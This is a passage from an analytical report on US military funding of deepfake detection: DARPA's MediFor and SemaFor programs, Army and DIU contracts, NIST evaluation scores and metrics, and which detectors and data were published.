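That comparison favored DefakeHop because the team had trained it on other videos from Celeb-DF, while the rivals' scores came mostly from detectors trained on different material. *DefakeHop++* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested a larger successor, with 238,000 parameters, under each condition separately. It scored about 97 percent when trained on Celeb-DF and 62 percent when trained on another collection. The detector's small size was not the main cause of the drop, since the best rival in the second test had 19.5 million parameters and reached only 67 percent.

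This undercuts the Army's case for the method. In the Army Research Laboratory's *Breakthrough Army technology is a game changer for deepfake detection* (2021), laboratory researcher Suya You criticized existing systems as so sensitive to their training data that they needed retraining in each new setting. DefakeHop++ had the same weakness. The laboratory also called DefakeHop robust to adversarial attacks, but the 2021 paper on DefakeHop tested it on compressed video, not against deliberate attempts to fool it.

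The small size may have been a military requirement, since the laboratory said it expected soldiers to carry vision devices with very low size, weight and power. The paper gave a civilian reason, a phone that warns its owner when a fake video plays. Both uses are plausible, but the laboratory gave no example of a soldier who would need to check a face-swap in combat. It was more specific about using the underlying mathematics to recognize targets and interpret scenes, and the team had already used it to classify gender in low-quality face images. Deepfake detection seems to have been one application of a general method that the Army wanted.

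DARPA had also helped pay for the method behind DefakeHop. Kuo was on Purdue's MediFor team, whose final report covers PixelHop, the technique that DefakeHop's feature extractor derives from. The tests in the report used standard collections of images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. Some of DARPA's forensics money therefore went to work on general image recognition, which the Army's detector later built on.

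The Army's interest then moved from faces to satellite images. *Geo-DefakeHop* (2021) used the same approach to detect fake satellite images, with between about 800 and 62,000 parameters. The paper acknowledges the Army Research Laboratory under an agreement whose number begins with W911NF. That prefix belongs to an Army contracting office that handles Army Research Office grants and some awards for other agencies, so the number alone does not show who chose the topic. The acknowledgment of the laboratory is better evidence, and two of the laboratory's researchers were co-authors.

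One version of the detector made no errors on clean images, so it scored 100 percent on F1, which penalizes both missed fakes and false alarms. The original DefakeHop scored 97 percent, and the method of the researchers who had assembled the test images scored 87 percent. The test was easy, though, because all the fakes came from one generator and showed three cities (Tacoma, Seattle and Beijing), and the team split the images at random, so the detector had seen the same cities and generator in training. Heavy added noise lowered the detector's F1 score to 96 percent.

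By December 2024, the laboratory was recruiting an intern to extend the work to maps and terrain models. The advertisement, the Army Educational Outreach Program's *Deepfake Detection* (2024), describes a fake satellite image that shows a nonexistent bridge on a marching route, or false obstacles that mislead a self-driving vehicle. It acknowledges that public concern about deepfakes has centered on people depicted without their consent, and calls fake geographic data "a far more nefarious threat". Few civilian funders would rank the two that way. In this case the military sponsor did change the subject of the research, although its funding was probably much smaller than DARPA's, and Purdue was already working on satellite images.

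Little Navy funding is documented in this field. No Office of Naval Research award is as well documented as Fridrich's grant or DefakeHop, though grants mentioned only at the end of a paper are easy to miss.

### A commercial detector for the intelligence agencies

The Pentagon's clearest purchase was from a company outside DARPA's programs. In June 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit, the office that brings commercial technology into the military, asked companies for tools to detect deepfakes and trace their source. DefenseScoop's *Why DIU is looking to speedily buy deepfake-detection technology* (2024) asked whether the Pentagon now preferred to buy such tools rather than make its own. A spokesperson said the unit worked with DARPA in a "complementary but distinct way" and was acting because the commercial market was mature. The unit's interest had grown after a start-up with a voice-checking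 product won a contest at the RSA security conference that year.

The Defense Innovation Unit used a procedure called a Commercial Solutions Opening. Companies describe a product they already have, and the unit invites the most promising to submit a full proposal at their own expense. Under the unit's general terms, the winner gets an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible contract outside most federal purchasing rules, to build a prototype. The procedure favors firms with working products, unlike a Broad Agency Announcement such as SemaFor's, which seeks research ideas. Awards often take 60 to 90 days, according to the unit's *Open Solicitations*. This call closed on 27 June, and the unit announced the winner more than five months later, on 5 December.

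Hive, a San Francisco company, won the contract, worth $2.4 million over two years, according to Biometric Update's *DoD awards contract for deepfake detection to Hive*. Hive said it would support the intelligence community with models that check video, images and audio. Its existing customers included Reddit, Bluesky and Truth Social, as well as Midjourney and Runway, which make generators. Its core business was finding harmful content for such platforms, including child sexual abuse material. The main change it announced for the Pentagon was that the software would run offline on the government's own machines, which would suit analysts who cannot send secret material to a company's servers.

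Civilian customers had shaped the detector and the Pentagon changed where it ran, which is not what a simple account of military steering would predict. The intelligence community, the main intended user of SemaFor, turned to a commercial product while Lockheed Martin was still finishing the SemaFor prototype. MeriTalk's *Pentagon to Prototype Deepfake Detection Tech* quoted the unit as saying it wanted to counter adversaries' use of deepfakes for "deception, fraud, disinformation and other malicious operations". That goal overlaps heavily with DARPA's stated purpose, though fraud was a minor concern in SemaFor.

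Hive's software checks whether a video, image or recording is machine-generated, while SemaFor aimed at the harder tasks of finding contradictions in meaning and judging intent. An agency could reasonably want both, so Hive's contract does not prove that SemaFor failed its users. But the first detector that the intelligence agencies are known to have bought commercially performs the simpler check, which Turek expected to matter less as generators spread. Lockheed Martin's 2024 order alone was worth eight times as much as Hive's contract, although Hive had already paid for developing its product.

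The unit also favored commercial tools in a challenge it ran with Japan's defense ministry on helping commanders make decisions during information warfare. In March 2025, PeakMetrics, which tracks narratives online, and Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, announced that they had won (PeakMetrics and Reality Defender, 2025).

The 2026 war with Iran showed what such users face, and that they do not always need a detector. *The Operational Threat of AI-Generated Disinformation* (Collins, 2026) described fake videos of a strike on the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. US Central Command replied that the missiles had not come close. It could find out the condition of its own ship without forensic software. Detectors are more useful when analysts receive footage of a place they cannot check, such as a supposed missile test inside another country, which is closer to the case DARPA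 had in mind.

### Taking SemaFor to market

DARPA has tried to create a commercial market for its own results. On 15 May 2025, Aptima (2025) announced a contract from DARPA's Commercial Strategy Office, set up in 2019, to explore commercial uses for SemaFor's tools. According to Spirtos (2025) in *DARPA Venture Horizons*, the office's aims include speeding up the commercialization of DARPA technology and keeping adversaries from investing in it. The office can influence who owns a company that sells the tools, but it has much less control over who uses SemaFor software that DARPA has already put in an open catalog.

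Aptima had led SemaFor's testing and evaluation, so it knew which tools worked and where they failed. The rule barring the evaluator from building detectors ended with the program, and Aptima now has a commercial interest in tools whose weaknesses it helped measure. Buyers who rely on the old test results should know about this interest.

According to Biometric Update, Aptima is to identify markets, build prototypes that work outside classified or military settings, and plan how to approach governments, civil society and companies. Biometric Update mentions social media firms, newsrooms, fact-checkers and election officials as possible customers. None of them was a primary user when DARPA designed SemaFor, and their needs are different. A newsroom may want an answer on one video within minutes, while SemaFor's central system ranked large collections for analysts. Aptima will have statistical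 as well as semantic methods to offer, because by fiscal 2025 DARPA described SemaFor as developing both.

The contract is weak evidence about military demand because its purpose is to find other customers. It does suggest that not many companies had sought out the tools on their own. It is unclear whether that reflects the quality of the tools, their fit with civilian needs or the cost of turning research code into a product.

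### Gaps in the contract records

Public notices often leave out the subject of the work. Defense Daily also reported a $9.7 million addition to another Lockheed Martin contract, with much of the work at the same New Jersey site, and described it only as a DARPA research project. Twenty-six bidders had competed for the contract, so the topic was known in the industry, but the notice did not show whether it involved synthetic media. Searching contract notices for words such as "forensics" or "deepfake" will miss contracts like that one, and the Pentagon does not announce classified purchases.

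Hive promised "unmatched detection accuracy and speed" in its announcement but gave no detection rate or false alarm rate, so outsiders cannot compare its detector with the SemaFor tools that the same users might have had. The company also did not describe its training data. DARPA-funded datasets and methods were public by then, so a commercial detector may have been built partly with them even if its maker never held a DARPA contract.

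These records don't show whether analysts use the software. The two-year Hive agreement ends around December 2026, and the Lockheed Martin order was due for completion two months earlier. A production contract for either system would be better evidence of demand than any award so far. The Pentagon could give Hive one without a new public competition, because federal law lets it move directly from a successful "other transaction" prototype to production if companies competed for the original agreement.

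## What the defense evaluations measured

Hive announced its detector for the intelligence agencies without giving an error rate. By contrast, researchers in DARPA's programs had to submit their systems to common tests, which a separate organization scored. Common tests let a sponsor compare systems, but they also steer research. A team that must show progress will work on what is tested and has little reason to work on a kind of forgery that never appears in the test.

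The people who ran MediFor's tests intended them to steer research. In *Media Forensics Challenge Evaluation Overview*, a talk at an Army-sponsored workshop, Fiscus and Guan (2020) asked how to "build the evaluation to drive the research directions" and pointed to the choice of tasks, test data and infrastructure. Fiscus and colleagues had already promised, in their overview of the 2018 tests, to keep driving research through annual challenges.

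### The Media Forensics Challenge

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, ran yearly evaluations for MediFor from 2017 to 2020 with DARPA funding. It called the first the Nimble Challenge and the rest the Media Forensics Challenge. By 2020 the challenge had six tasks.

| Task | Question for the system |
|---|---|
| Manipulation detection and localization | Has someone altered this image or video, and where? |
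| Splice detection and localization | Does this image contain part of that one? |
| Provenance filtering | Which of about 2 million images are related to this one? |
| Provenance graph building | In what order did people make those images from one another? |
| Camera verification | Did this particular camera take the picture? |
| Event verification | Does the picture come from the event someone says it shows? |

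The two provenance tasks concerned the image histories that Purdue's team worked on, not records attached to files. For event verification in 2020, NIST used 12 events, including six hurricanes, a Berlin marathon and a Chicago blizzard. Little in the list of tasks is specifically military. For example, both an intelligence analyst and a fact-checker would ask whether a photograph comes from the place and day in its caption.

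Participation varied widely between tasks. In 2018, 17 teams entered image manipulation detection, three entered the provenance tasks and two entered event verification. In 2020, 12 teams submitted 82 systems for detecting altered images, while one team entered splice detection. Including a task was therefore not enough to attract many teams, although some teams' contracts may have covered only some of the tasks.

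To score an answer, NIST had to know exactly how each picture had been altered, which is almost impossible to reconstruct afterwards. The contractor PAR Government wrote software that recorded each step while a person edited an image, including which pixels changed. Other software then varied the finished fakes, for example by saving them at several compression levels, and made more fakes with no human editor. *2018 Media Forensics Challenges (MFC18)* (Lee, Yates and colleagues, 2020) gives the share of wholly automatic fakes in the main 2018 image test as 39 percent.

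NIST could test only a sample of the possible combinations of edits. Its editors had about 70 operations available and typically applied about four to a picture. Testing every sequence of four at two strengths, with 125 examples of each, would have taken 6 billion images. Because of this sampling, the score did not show which edit was responsible when a system missed a picture that someone had cropped, blurred and recolored.

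For detection, NIST's main measure was AUC, on which guessing scores 50 percent. It also reported the detection rate at a 5 percent false alarm rate. For localization it used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the pixels or frames a system marks with those someone really changed:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of altered and authentic items that the system marks, and FN and TN are the numbers of each that it leaves unmarked. A perfect answer scores 1 and a random one about 0. If 4 of a video's 16 frames are altered and the system marks 6 frames, 2 of them correctly, the score is 8/√2880, or about 0.15.

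NIST's "opt-in" rule let systems skip items. For example, a method that checks whether the light on a face matches the light in the scene can't assess a picture without faces, and if it has to guess, its score will understate what it can do. NIST therefore scored each system twice, once on all items and once on only those it answered, and published the share it answered. According to *Media Forensics Challenge Evaluation Overview Talk* (Guan and Fiscus, 2020), the aim was to avoid penalizing systems for skipping items.

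The rule that let systems decline to answer probably protected a variety of methods, because a laboratory with a narrow physical method could still show good results. It also made scores easy to misread. In 2020 Kitware's system had an AUC of 95 percent on pictures that had gone through social media processing, but it answered only 27 percent of the time.

### Scores from 2017 to 2020

Lee and colleagues report that image detection improved slightly between 2017 and 2018 and that performance on the provenance tasks improved much more, though both the systems and the test data had changed. In 2018 the best image system had an AUC of 83 percent and detected 47 percent of the fakes at a 5 percent false alarm rate. The best video system had an AUC of 59 percent, not far above guessing.

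The best image AUC was 87 percent in 2019 and 81 percent in 2020, when the evaluation used a new set of 20,000 images (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, 2020, *2020 MediFor Challenge Evaluation Overview*). Purdue's team, working with the Politecnico di Milano, nearly matched the leader and detected 44 percent of fakes at a 5 percent false alarm rate. One of its systems raised the AUC to 85.5 percent by answering only 63 percent of the items, which would leave an analyst with no answer for the rest.

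The best AUC for video had reached 92 percent by 2020, but the same system detected only 27 percent of fakes at a 5 percent false alarm rate. This is possible because AUC averages a detector's performance over every possible setting, including settings that produce too many false alarms to be practical. A team that works only to raise AUC can improve its detector at settings nobody would use.

Video systems did far better when NIST let them read the file's header as well as its pixels. With both, the University of Florence's system reached an AUC of 99 percent and caught 94 percent of fakes at a 5 percent false alarm rate. Header evidence is most useful for files taken directly from a phone or computer, because platforms rewrite uploaded files. The method would probably suit an analyst with captured devices or a detective with a suspect's phone better than a fact-checker looking at a repost.

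Systems remained poor at locating alterations. The best score for marking altered regions in images was 0.26 in 2018 and 0.25 in 2020. NIST used 117 videos to test whether systems could find which part of a video's running time had been altered, and the best score was 0.003 when systems had to answer every item.

The yearly scores for images do not show steady progress, but NIST made new test material each year, and forgers' tools had improved. Guan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC) 2020-2021*, reported that scores fell whenever they renewed the test data and that detectors then needed retraining. A flat score could therefore mean either that teams kept up with harder fakes or that they learned little.

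One team's system had an AUC of 81 percent on the 2019 images. After NIST released the answers, the team trained the system on those images and it scored 99 percent on the same test. A system trained on the answers will do well whether or not it has learned anything general, so the improvement is poor evidence that larger and more varied training data helps, though Guan and colleagues took it partly that way.

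The retrained system has the highest score in the image table of NIST's *Open Media Forensics Challenge*, the public successor to the MediFor tests. The next entry has an AUC of 62 percent. The gap partly reflects the retraining, but DARPA's teams were already ahead of outsiders before it. During MediFor, NIST required complete software packages that it could run itself on hidden data. This was a sound precaution against cheating, but it kept most outside researchers from taking part. Outsiders who joined later told NIST that they lacked time, money and training data.

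### Where the face-swap benchmarks came from

The NIST tests do not explain why so much published research is about face-swaps, since face manipulation was one of 17 categories of edit that NIST scored separately in 2020, alongside cropping, cloning and blurring. NIST's first test on GAN images, in 2018, included only 855 altered pictures, and Lee and colleagues warned readers to interpret the results cautiously because many of the fakes also contained ordinary edits such as color correction.

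However, DARPA-funded researchers also made their own datasets, and NIST's list of these includes the face-swap benchmarks FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF. If MediFor money pushed the wider field toward faces, it probably did so more through the researchers' datasets than through DARPA's official test, which was much broader.

### SemaFor's targets

For SemaFor, Turek set numerical targets before choosing any performers. In each phase, the systems had to reach a specified detection rate at a specified false alarm rate, and the same two figures applied to attribution.

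To judge the targets, suppose a system screens a million items, of which 1 percent are falsified, the same share as in the large test DARPA planned for SemaFor. That makes 10,000 fakes and 990,000 authentic items.

| Phase | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Fakes caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 8,000 | 99,000 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 85% | 8% | 8,500 | 79,200 | 9.7% |
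| 3 | 90% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15.4% |

Authentic items outnumber fakes 99 to 1, so more than five of every six alarms would be false even if a system met the final target.

The phase 1 target only required detection on whole news stories to match what existing tools achieved on single images, which Turek gave as 80 percent detection at 10 percent false alarms. He put people's detection rate for deepfakes at 60 percent. The program was meant to get harder as the numerical targets rose and the material moved from single articles to collections about weapons. The final target was much more demanding. At 5 percent false alarms, Purdue's 2020 image system caught about half the share of fakes that SemaFor wanted, although a news story offers more clues than one picture.

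Turek also set accuracy targets of 70, 80 and then 85 percent for ranking media by malice. For comparison, he put sentiment analysis at 70 to 80 percent on a different measure. Accuracy here means agreement with labels that someone in the program had to assign, so teams had an incentive to reproduce the labelers' idea of malice.

The evaluator's job was to run tests every eight months, measure how well people did on the same tasks, and look for accidental patterns in the data. If every fake in a test had passed through the same editing program, for instance, a detector could score well by recognizing that program.

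### Who can use a detector like that

SemaFor's targets suit an analyst who has more items than they can review. In the example, the phase 3 system cuts a million items to 58,500 and raises the share of fakes from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 6.5. It misses 1,000 fakes, but an analyst working without it would miss far more.

Nobody will read 58,500 items either, so the analyst depends on the top of the ranking. The system's usefulness there depends on how many fakes it catches at a very low false alarm rate. If it caught a third of the fakes at a rate of 0.1 percent, about 77 percent of its flags would be right. Neither SemaFor's detection targets nor NIST's headline measures covered performance at false alarm rates that low.

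A system that meets the phase 3 target flags 90 percent of fakes and 5 percent of authentic items, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a court exhibit is fake by 18. If the odds were 1 to 99 beforehand, the exhibit is still probably authentic, but if they were even, there is about a 95 percent chance that it is fake. The judge would need to know the starting odds, which the detector cannot supply, and whether the 5 percent rate holds for files like the exhibit. NIST now plans guidelines for training forensic examiners to test software themselves on scenarios that match their cases, which would help with checking the 5 percent rate.

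A newsroom usually has a few important clips to check, and it can do harm by accepting a fake or by rejecting an authentic video. At the phase 3 target, it would doubt 1 in 20 authentic videos, which could include footage of an atrocity that a government wants to dismiss as fake.

A person in a fake intimate image knows it is fake but needs to convince others. With a 10 percent miss rate, one in ten such people would get a result that supports the forger. False alarms matter less to them, unless a detector wrongly flags a genuine recording as fake and the person who made it uses that result to deny it.

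DARPA designed SemaFor for analysts, so it made sense to set targets that suit them. Those targets become a problem when other people use the tools and assume that a system that passed the test is accurate enough for their own purposes.

### The AI FORCE challenges

In its last months, SemaFor funded four public contests called the AI Forensics Open Research Challenge Evaluations (AI FORCE). They opened roughly a month apart, starting in May 2024.

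Entrants in the opening contest had to separate real images from fully AI-generated ones, and photographs edited by hand counted as real. The doctored picture of Iran's 2008 missile test, the kind of forgery that inspired MediFor, would therefore have counted as real. This rule is a reasonable way to isolate one technical question, but a detector tuned to it would classify doctored photographs as real.

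Entrants in the June contest had to name the model behind a generated image. In the more unusual July task, they had to determine whether the person shown in a synthetic video was also the "puppeteer" whose movements drove it. According to DARPA's *Avatar Attribution Synthetic Talking-Head Videos* (2024), the organizers assumed that some synthetic videos of a person are legitimate, such as a training film an actor has agreed to. The July task comes closer to the question of consent than testing whether a video is synthetic does, although a person can consent to having someone else drive their likeness.

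In the final contest, entrants had to tell generated speech from recordings of people. DARPA's *Detection of AI-Generated Synthetic Audio* (2024) also examined whether ordinary processing of a real recording makes the distinction harder. SemaFor's solicitation had treated cloned voices as a minor concern, so the contests gave more prominence to a harm that had grown since.

None of the four contests required entrants to find contradictions between media or to judge intent, the two tasks that set SemaFor apart from earlier programs. This may be entirely because single-medium contests are much easier to set up and score. But the contests still gave outside researchers a reason to work on the statistical detection that SemaFor was meant to move beyond.

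### Tests on fakes from circulation

Laboratory tests use fakes that researchers made for the purpose. Recent studies have collected fakes that people posted, and detectors do much worse on them.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) assembled 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from social media and from users of a detection platform. The material came from 88 websites in 52 languages. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50 percent lower for video, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. A detector that loses half its AUC does no better than chance. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of human forensic analysts. Some of the drop may come from how the material was chosen, because people tend to send a detection service the items they cannot judge themselves.

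*Fit for Purpose* is the most useful of these studies for judging DARPA's programs because it included three detectors from SemaFor. It used 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes that fact-checkers or news media had verified. The deepfakes were mostly American and mostly posted on X. The study compared the SemaFor detectors with 12 academic detectors, commercial services, and general AI models that can interpret images. The table gives AUC for some of them.

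| Detector | Origin | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRM | Academic, best on images | 74.8% | 69.8% |
| PG-FDD | Academic, best on videos | 65.5% | 73.7% |
| CNNDetection | SemaFor | 42.5% | 66.0% |
| Kitware's detector | SemaFor | 57.2% | 53.5% |
| GANattribution | SemaFor | 29.8% | 50.6% |
| Hive | Commercial | 94.5% | 78.0% |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 95.8% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | General AI model | 96.6% | 85.3% |

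An AUC well below 50 percent, like GANattribution's on images, means that the detector tended to rate authentic images as more suspicious than fakes. At its standard setting, Kitware's detector classified more than 99 percent of the fake images as real. A better setting would help, but its AUC shows that the detector could hardly tell real images from fakes at any setting.

A detector that called every image fake would have been right 86 percent of the time, which implies about 200 fakes and only 32 authentic images. With so few authentic images, each false alarm changes the false alarm rate by about 3 percentage points, so the results cannot show whether any system meets a 5 percent limit. GPT-5 and other paid models may also have searched the web. Fact-checkers had already written about these fakes, so a model could have found the answer without examining the picture.

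The study also gives independent figures for Hive, the company that won the intelligence agencies' contract. Hive's public service classified 18.5 percent of fake images and 66 percent of fake videos as authentic. Its accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged 1 of the 32 authentic images and 3 of the 32 authentic videos. The Pentagon's version may perform differently.

More recent results are similar. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that no commercial system reached 90 percent accuracy on Deepfake-Eval-2024. It also cites two other benchmarks. Leading detectors performed close to chance on Chameleon, a collection of generated images that had fooled people, and simple changes to picture quality defeated most open-source detectors in a benchmark from Sumsub. NIST reports a loss of 45 to 50 percent between academic tests and operational use, but that range is so close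 to the Deepfake-Eval-2024 figures that it is probably the same finding.

### Is poor transfer a defense problem?

Meta's contest is the best comparison from outside defense because an internet company ran it with its own data. More than 2,000 people took part, and the winning model was right 65 percent of the time on a hidden set that included difficult real-world examples, according to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020). Poor transfer is therefore not unique to military-funded research. Academic detectors also did badly in *Fit for Purpose*, but they are a weaker comparison because some of that research built on datasets DARPA had helped fund.

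The SemaFor detectors did worse than most of the academic ones, more likely because of their training data than their sponsor. The study trained the academic detectors on a recent collection covering many generators, while the SemaFor detectors had been trained on a few older generators, often only one type. The study did not retrain the SemaFor detectors on the newer collection, which would be needed to separate the two explanations.

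A detector trained on older fakes can still work on newer ones. In *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, Guan, Zhang and Horan (2024) trained two systems on fakes from older generators and tested them on fakes from newer ones. One struggled and the other worked well, so a detector's design evidently matters.

DARPA's testing methods were in some ways better than the field's usual practice. NIST replaced its test material every year and kept part of it hidden, whereas academic researchers often reused the same public collections until scores on them were nearly perfect. SemaFor went further and paid teams to supply new kinds of fakes throughout the program. These methods should have made the detectors more robust, at least while the funding lasted.

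Defense funding more plausibly affected what happened afterwards. A DARPA program ends on schedule, and *Fit for Purpose* suggests that its detectors did badly partly because nobody was updating them. Commercial companies lose customers if their products fall behind. DARPA's fixed terms are an agency habit and have little to do with military priorities, but they suit this field poorly because detectors must keep up with new generators to stay accurate.

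After MediFor ended, NIST kept the challenge open to the public but did not pay participants, and its tables for video manipulation remained empty. Its deepfake image task reused the 2018 GAN images, which NIST's own staff had told readers to treat with caution. Entrants were still submitting results on those images in June 2024, a month after AI FORCE opened with a contest on newer generated images.

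## What was published and what was withheld

NIST's public tables recorded the scores of the performers' systems, but outsiders could check or reuse a system only if its makers released it. Whether they did depended largely on how the Pentagon categorized the work. Within one program, some performers could publish freely while others needed DARPA's written permission.

### The rules on release

A 1985 presidential directive, which DARPA's *Fundamental Research* reproduces, set out the central distinction between fundamental research and work whose results companies or governments ordinarily restrict. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. The restricted category covers proprietary research and industrial development, design and production.

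According to DARPA's *Public Release*, the agency does not review papers from unclassified fundamental research before they are published. For all other work, a clause in the award forbids performers to publish any information developed under the award without written approval from DARPA's Public Release Center. DARPA used nearly the same clause in 2016, so performers in both programs worked under this restriction.

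Since 2010, Pentagon policy has normally treated applied research as fundamental, and therefore free to publish, when a university does it on campus, but not when a company does it. DARPA budgeted MediFor as applied research, so a professor and a company engineer working on the same detector could face different publication rules. The exemption depends on who does the work, so a university can publish freely even as a subcontractor to a company that needs permission.

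Published papers are a lopsided sample of what DARPA paid for, because companies do most of the agency's work. If the forensics programs resembled the agency as a whole, most of the money went to work that researchers could publish only with approval. Approval may have been easy to get, and some company work was published.

A team can publish a paper about a detector without releasing the detector itself. On its form for requesting public release, DARPA (2025) asks whether the submission includes program software and whether the material is contracted fundamental research.

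The Pentagon also labels technical documents with distribution statements. Statement A, which appears on Turek's slides for SemaFor bidders, means anyone may have the document. Other statements restrict who may have it, for example to government agencies or defense contractors.

Controlled unclassified information is material that agencies must protect even though it is not classified. SemaFor had its own guide to this material, and DARPA told bidders that any open data they used for training had to comply with the guide, rules on personal information and human subjects, and the data's license terms. DARPA reportedly exempted basic algorithms from these controls, so a detector's design could be public while the version that analysts use, trained on government material, stayed closed.

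DARPA was more open about test data. Turek wanted the evaluator to explain how it would obtain data that it could release to other researchers during the program. When a bidder asked whether the data would be public, the agency said only that it was "interested in sharing data with the community". Neither the slides nor the answers contain a comparable request to release the detection teams' training data.

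The rules on personal information and licensing may also have affected the choice of subject. News photographs and politicians' speeches are much easier to share legally and ethically than private voice messages and intimate images, so a sponsor that wants shareable data will tend to get data about public figures.

### Purdue's final report

The 212-page final report of Purdue's MediFor team is a good example of what was published openly. It carries Statement A and is available to "the general public, including foreign nations". The Air Force exempted it from security and policy review because it was contracted fundamental research. The report covers each university's methods and results and includes a bibliography of about nine pages. Purdue and its partners also listed the software they had delivered, some of it in Docker containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run.

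The team published ways to defeat forensic tests as well as ways to run them. The Politecnico di Milano's part includes a method for anonymizing an image by inpainting, in which software repaints parts of the picture so that an examiner can no longer match it to a camera. The University of Siena tested how well detectors survived deliberate attacks. Anyone can download this material, including forgers, which counts strongly against the idea that defense money forced universities to keep sensitive work quiet. (Whether publication helps forgers more than defenders is a separate dispute.)

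A list of delivered software does not give readers the software itself. Purdue's team supplied its tools, through the program's interfaces, to the performers building the integrated MediFor system. Some methods also need data that a printed report cannot hold. New York University worked on estimating when and where a video was recorded from traces of the electricity supply. The frequency of mains power drifts slightly all the time, and electric lights flicker with it, so a video shot under those lights records the drift. An examiner can compare that record with a log of the power grid's frequency. The university ran recorders that sent such logs to a server. Even a reader who has learned the method needs a log for the right place and time to use it.

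### The SemaFor catalog

DARPA introduced an open catalog of SemaFor tools on 14 March 2024 in *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024) and promised to add more as they matured. SemaFor's *Analytic Catalog* (2024) has 17 entries and gives 19 March 2024 as the date of its last update, five days after the announcement and six months before the program ended.

| Entry | Medium | What it examines | Type of clue |
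|---|---|---|---|
| News image attribution | News articles with images | Image compression settings typical of 30 news sites | Statistical |
| Face-warping detector | Video | Distortions around a swapped face | Statistical |
| CNN Detmatch | Image | Traces of neural image generators | Statistical |
| Contrastive domain adaptation | Text | Patterns typical of text generators | Statistical |
| Twitter timeline detector | Text | Changes in writing style across an account's posts | Statistical |
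| J-Guard | Text | Departures from the way journalists write | Mixed |
| Face GAN detector | Image | How closely one generator can reproduce a face | Statistical |
| GAN image attribution | Image | Traces of early GANs | Statistical |
| Splicing detector | Image | Optical mismatch between a pasted region and its background | Statistical |
| Voice-cloning attribution (two entries) | Audio | Traces of two named voice-cloning tools | Statistical |
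| Synthetic speech detection (four entries) | Audio | Patterns in a recording's frequencies over time | Statistical |
| Political bias study | Text | How language models' political leanings affect misinformation detection | Meaning |
| Knowledge Card | Text | Misinformation, with help from specialized knowledge models | Meaning |

Six entries are for audio, five for text, four for images, one for video, and one for news articles with images. SemaFor labels one of the five text tools as an image tool, evidently by mistake.

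Going by the descriptions, 14 of the 17 entries concern statistical traces. J-Guard is a borderline case because it relies on knowledge of how journalists write but does not check whether an article's claims make sense. That leaves two entries about meaning, one of which is mainly a study of language models. On the same website, SemaFor's *What is Semantic Forensics?* describes purely statistical methods as "no longer adequate for identifying falsified media".

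The gap is widest for contradictions between media, which DARPA had described to bidders as a key challenge of the program. None of the entries checks for them. The only entry that accepts a whole news article examines just how the site compressed the pictures. It also attributes every article to one of 30 news sites, even a forgery from somewhere else.

The two audio entries on attribution have a similar problem, because they identify the cloning tool but not the organization or person behind the fake. Knowing the tool can help an investigator link several fakes, though thousands of people may use the same tool.

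Some entries do fit the program's aims. The face GAN detector searches for the closest face that the StyleGAN2 generator can produce and shows it to the analyst beside the suspect picture. If the two are nearly identical, the picture is probably generated. This is the kind of visible evidence DARPA had promised analysts, although the method works only for StyleGAN2 and its variants. The political bias study addresses a question close to the one critics asked in 2019 about whose judgment the software would apply. SemaFor funded and then publicized this research on a weakness of its own approach.

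The four speech detectors are versions of one tool, and counting them as one leaves 14 distinct entries. One version scores a whole recording. The others split it into windows of 12, 18 or 24 seconds and keep the highest score. This should help them catch a short fake passage in a long recording, but it also gives a long authentic recording more chances to set off a false alarm. All four entries include a note that Purdue's source code is "to be published soon". The note was still there when SemaFor stopped updating the catalog, though Purdue may have posted the code elsewhere.

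Several tools were old by the time of release. SemaFor credits two of them, the face-warping and splicing detectors, to work under MediFor. The splicing detector's weights (the numbers it learned in training) date from December 2020. The attribution tool for GAN images was trained on images from generators that preceded diffusion models, the method behind most popular image generators in 2024. It is probably the GANattribution detector that did so badly in *Fit for Purpose*.

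DARPA said its two programs had produced "hundreds of analytics and methods", so the catalog holds a small fraction of them. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because researchers published other code with their papers and DARPA may have counted every version of a tool, as the catalog does with the speech detectors. Most of the contacts in the catalog work at Kitware, Purdue and three other universities, so the catalog may reflect which teams released code quickly more than what the whole program built.

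The mix of published work still matters for judging skew. DARPA asked for research on meaning, but the public mostly received the kind of detector that forensic laboratories were already making. The research on meaning may have gone into the prototype for analysts, or the teams may have produced little that worked. Either way, the catalog gave other researchers little of it to build on.

### The Digital Safety Research Institute

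In March 2025 DARPA handed AI FORCE, SemaFor's public contest, to the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes. The two signed a cooperative research and development agreement, which under US law lets an agency share staff, equipment and know-how with a partner but not pay it. The duties DARPA announced for the institute do not include maintaining the detectors in the catalog.

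The institute has since run contests under the name SAFE, one for each of three media. *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) described the one on generated speech. Its organizers were concerned about more realistic voices and about laundering, which is processing that hides a generator's traces. Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues (2026) reported on a contest to distinguish real from synthetic video, which they held with a workshop at a major computer vision conference in 2025.

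The image contest asks entrants to detect and locate edits, a task that MediFor also set. AI FORCE's opening contest had counted photographs edited by hand as real. The Digital Safety Research Institute published a pilot dataset and an example entry, which should make it easier for outsiders to take part than it was during MediFor. Entrants upload their detectors as web services to the institute's testing platform. This lets organizers keep the test material hidden, but it doesn't require entrants to publish their detectors.

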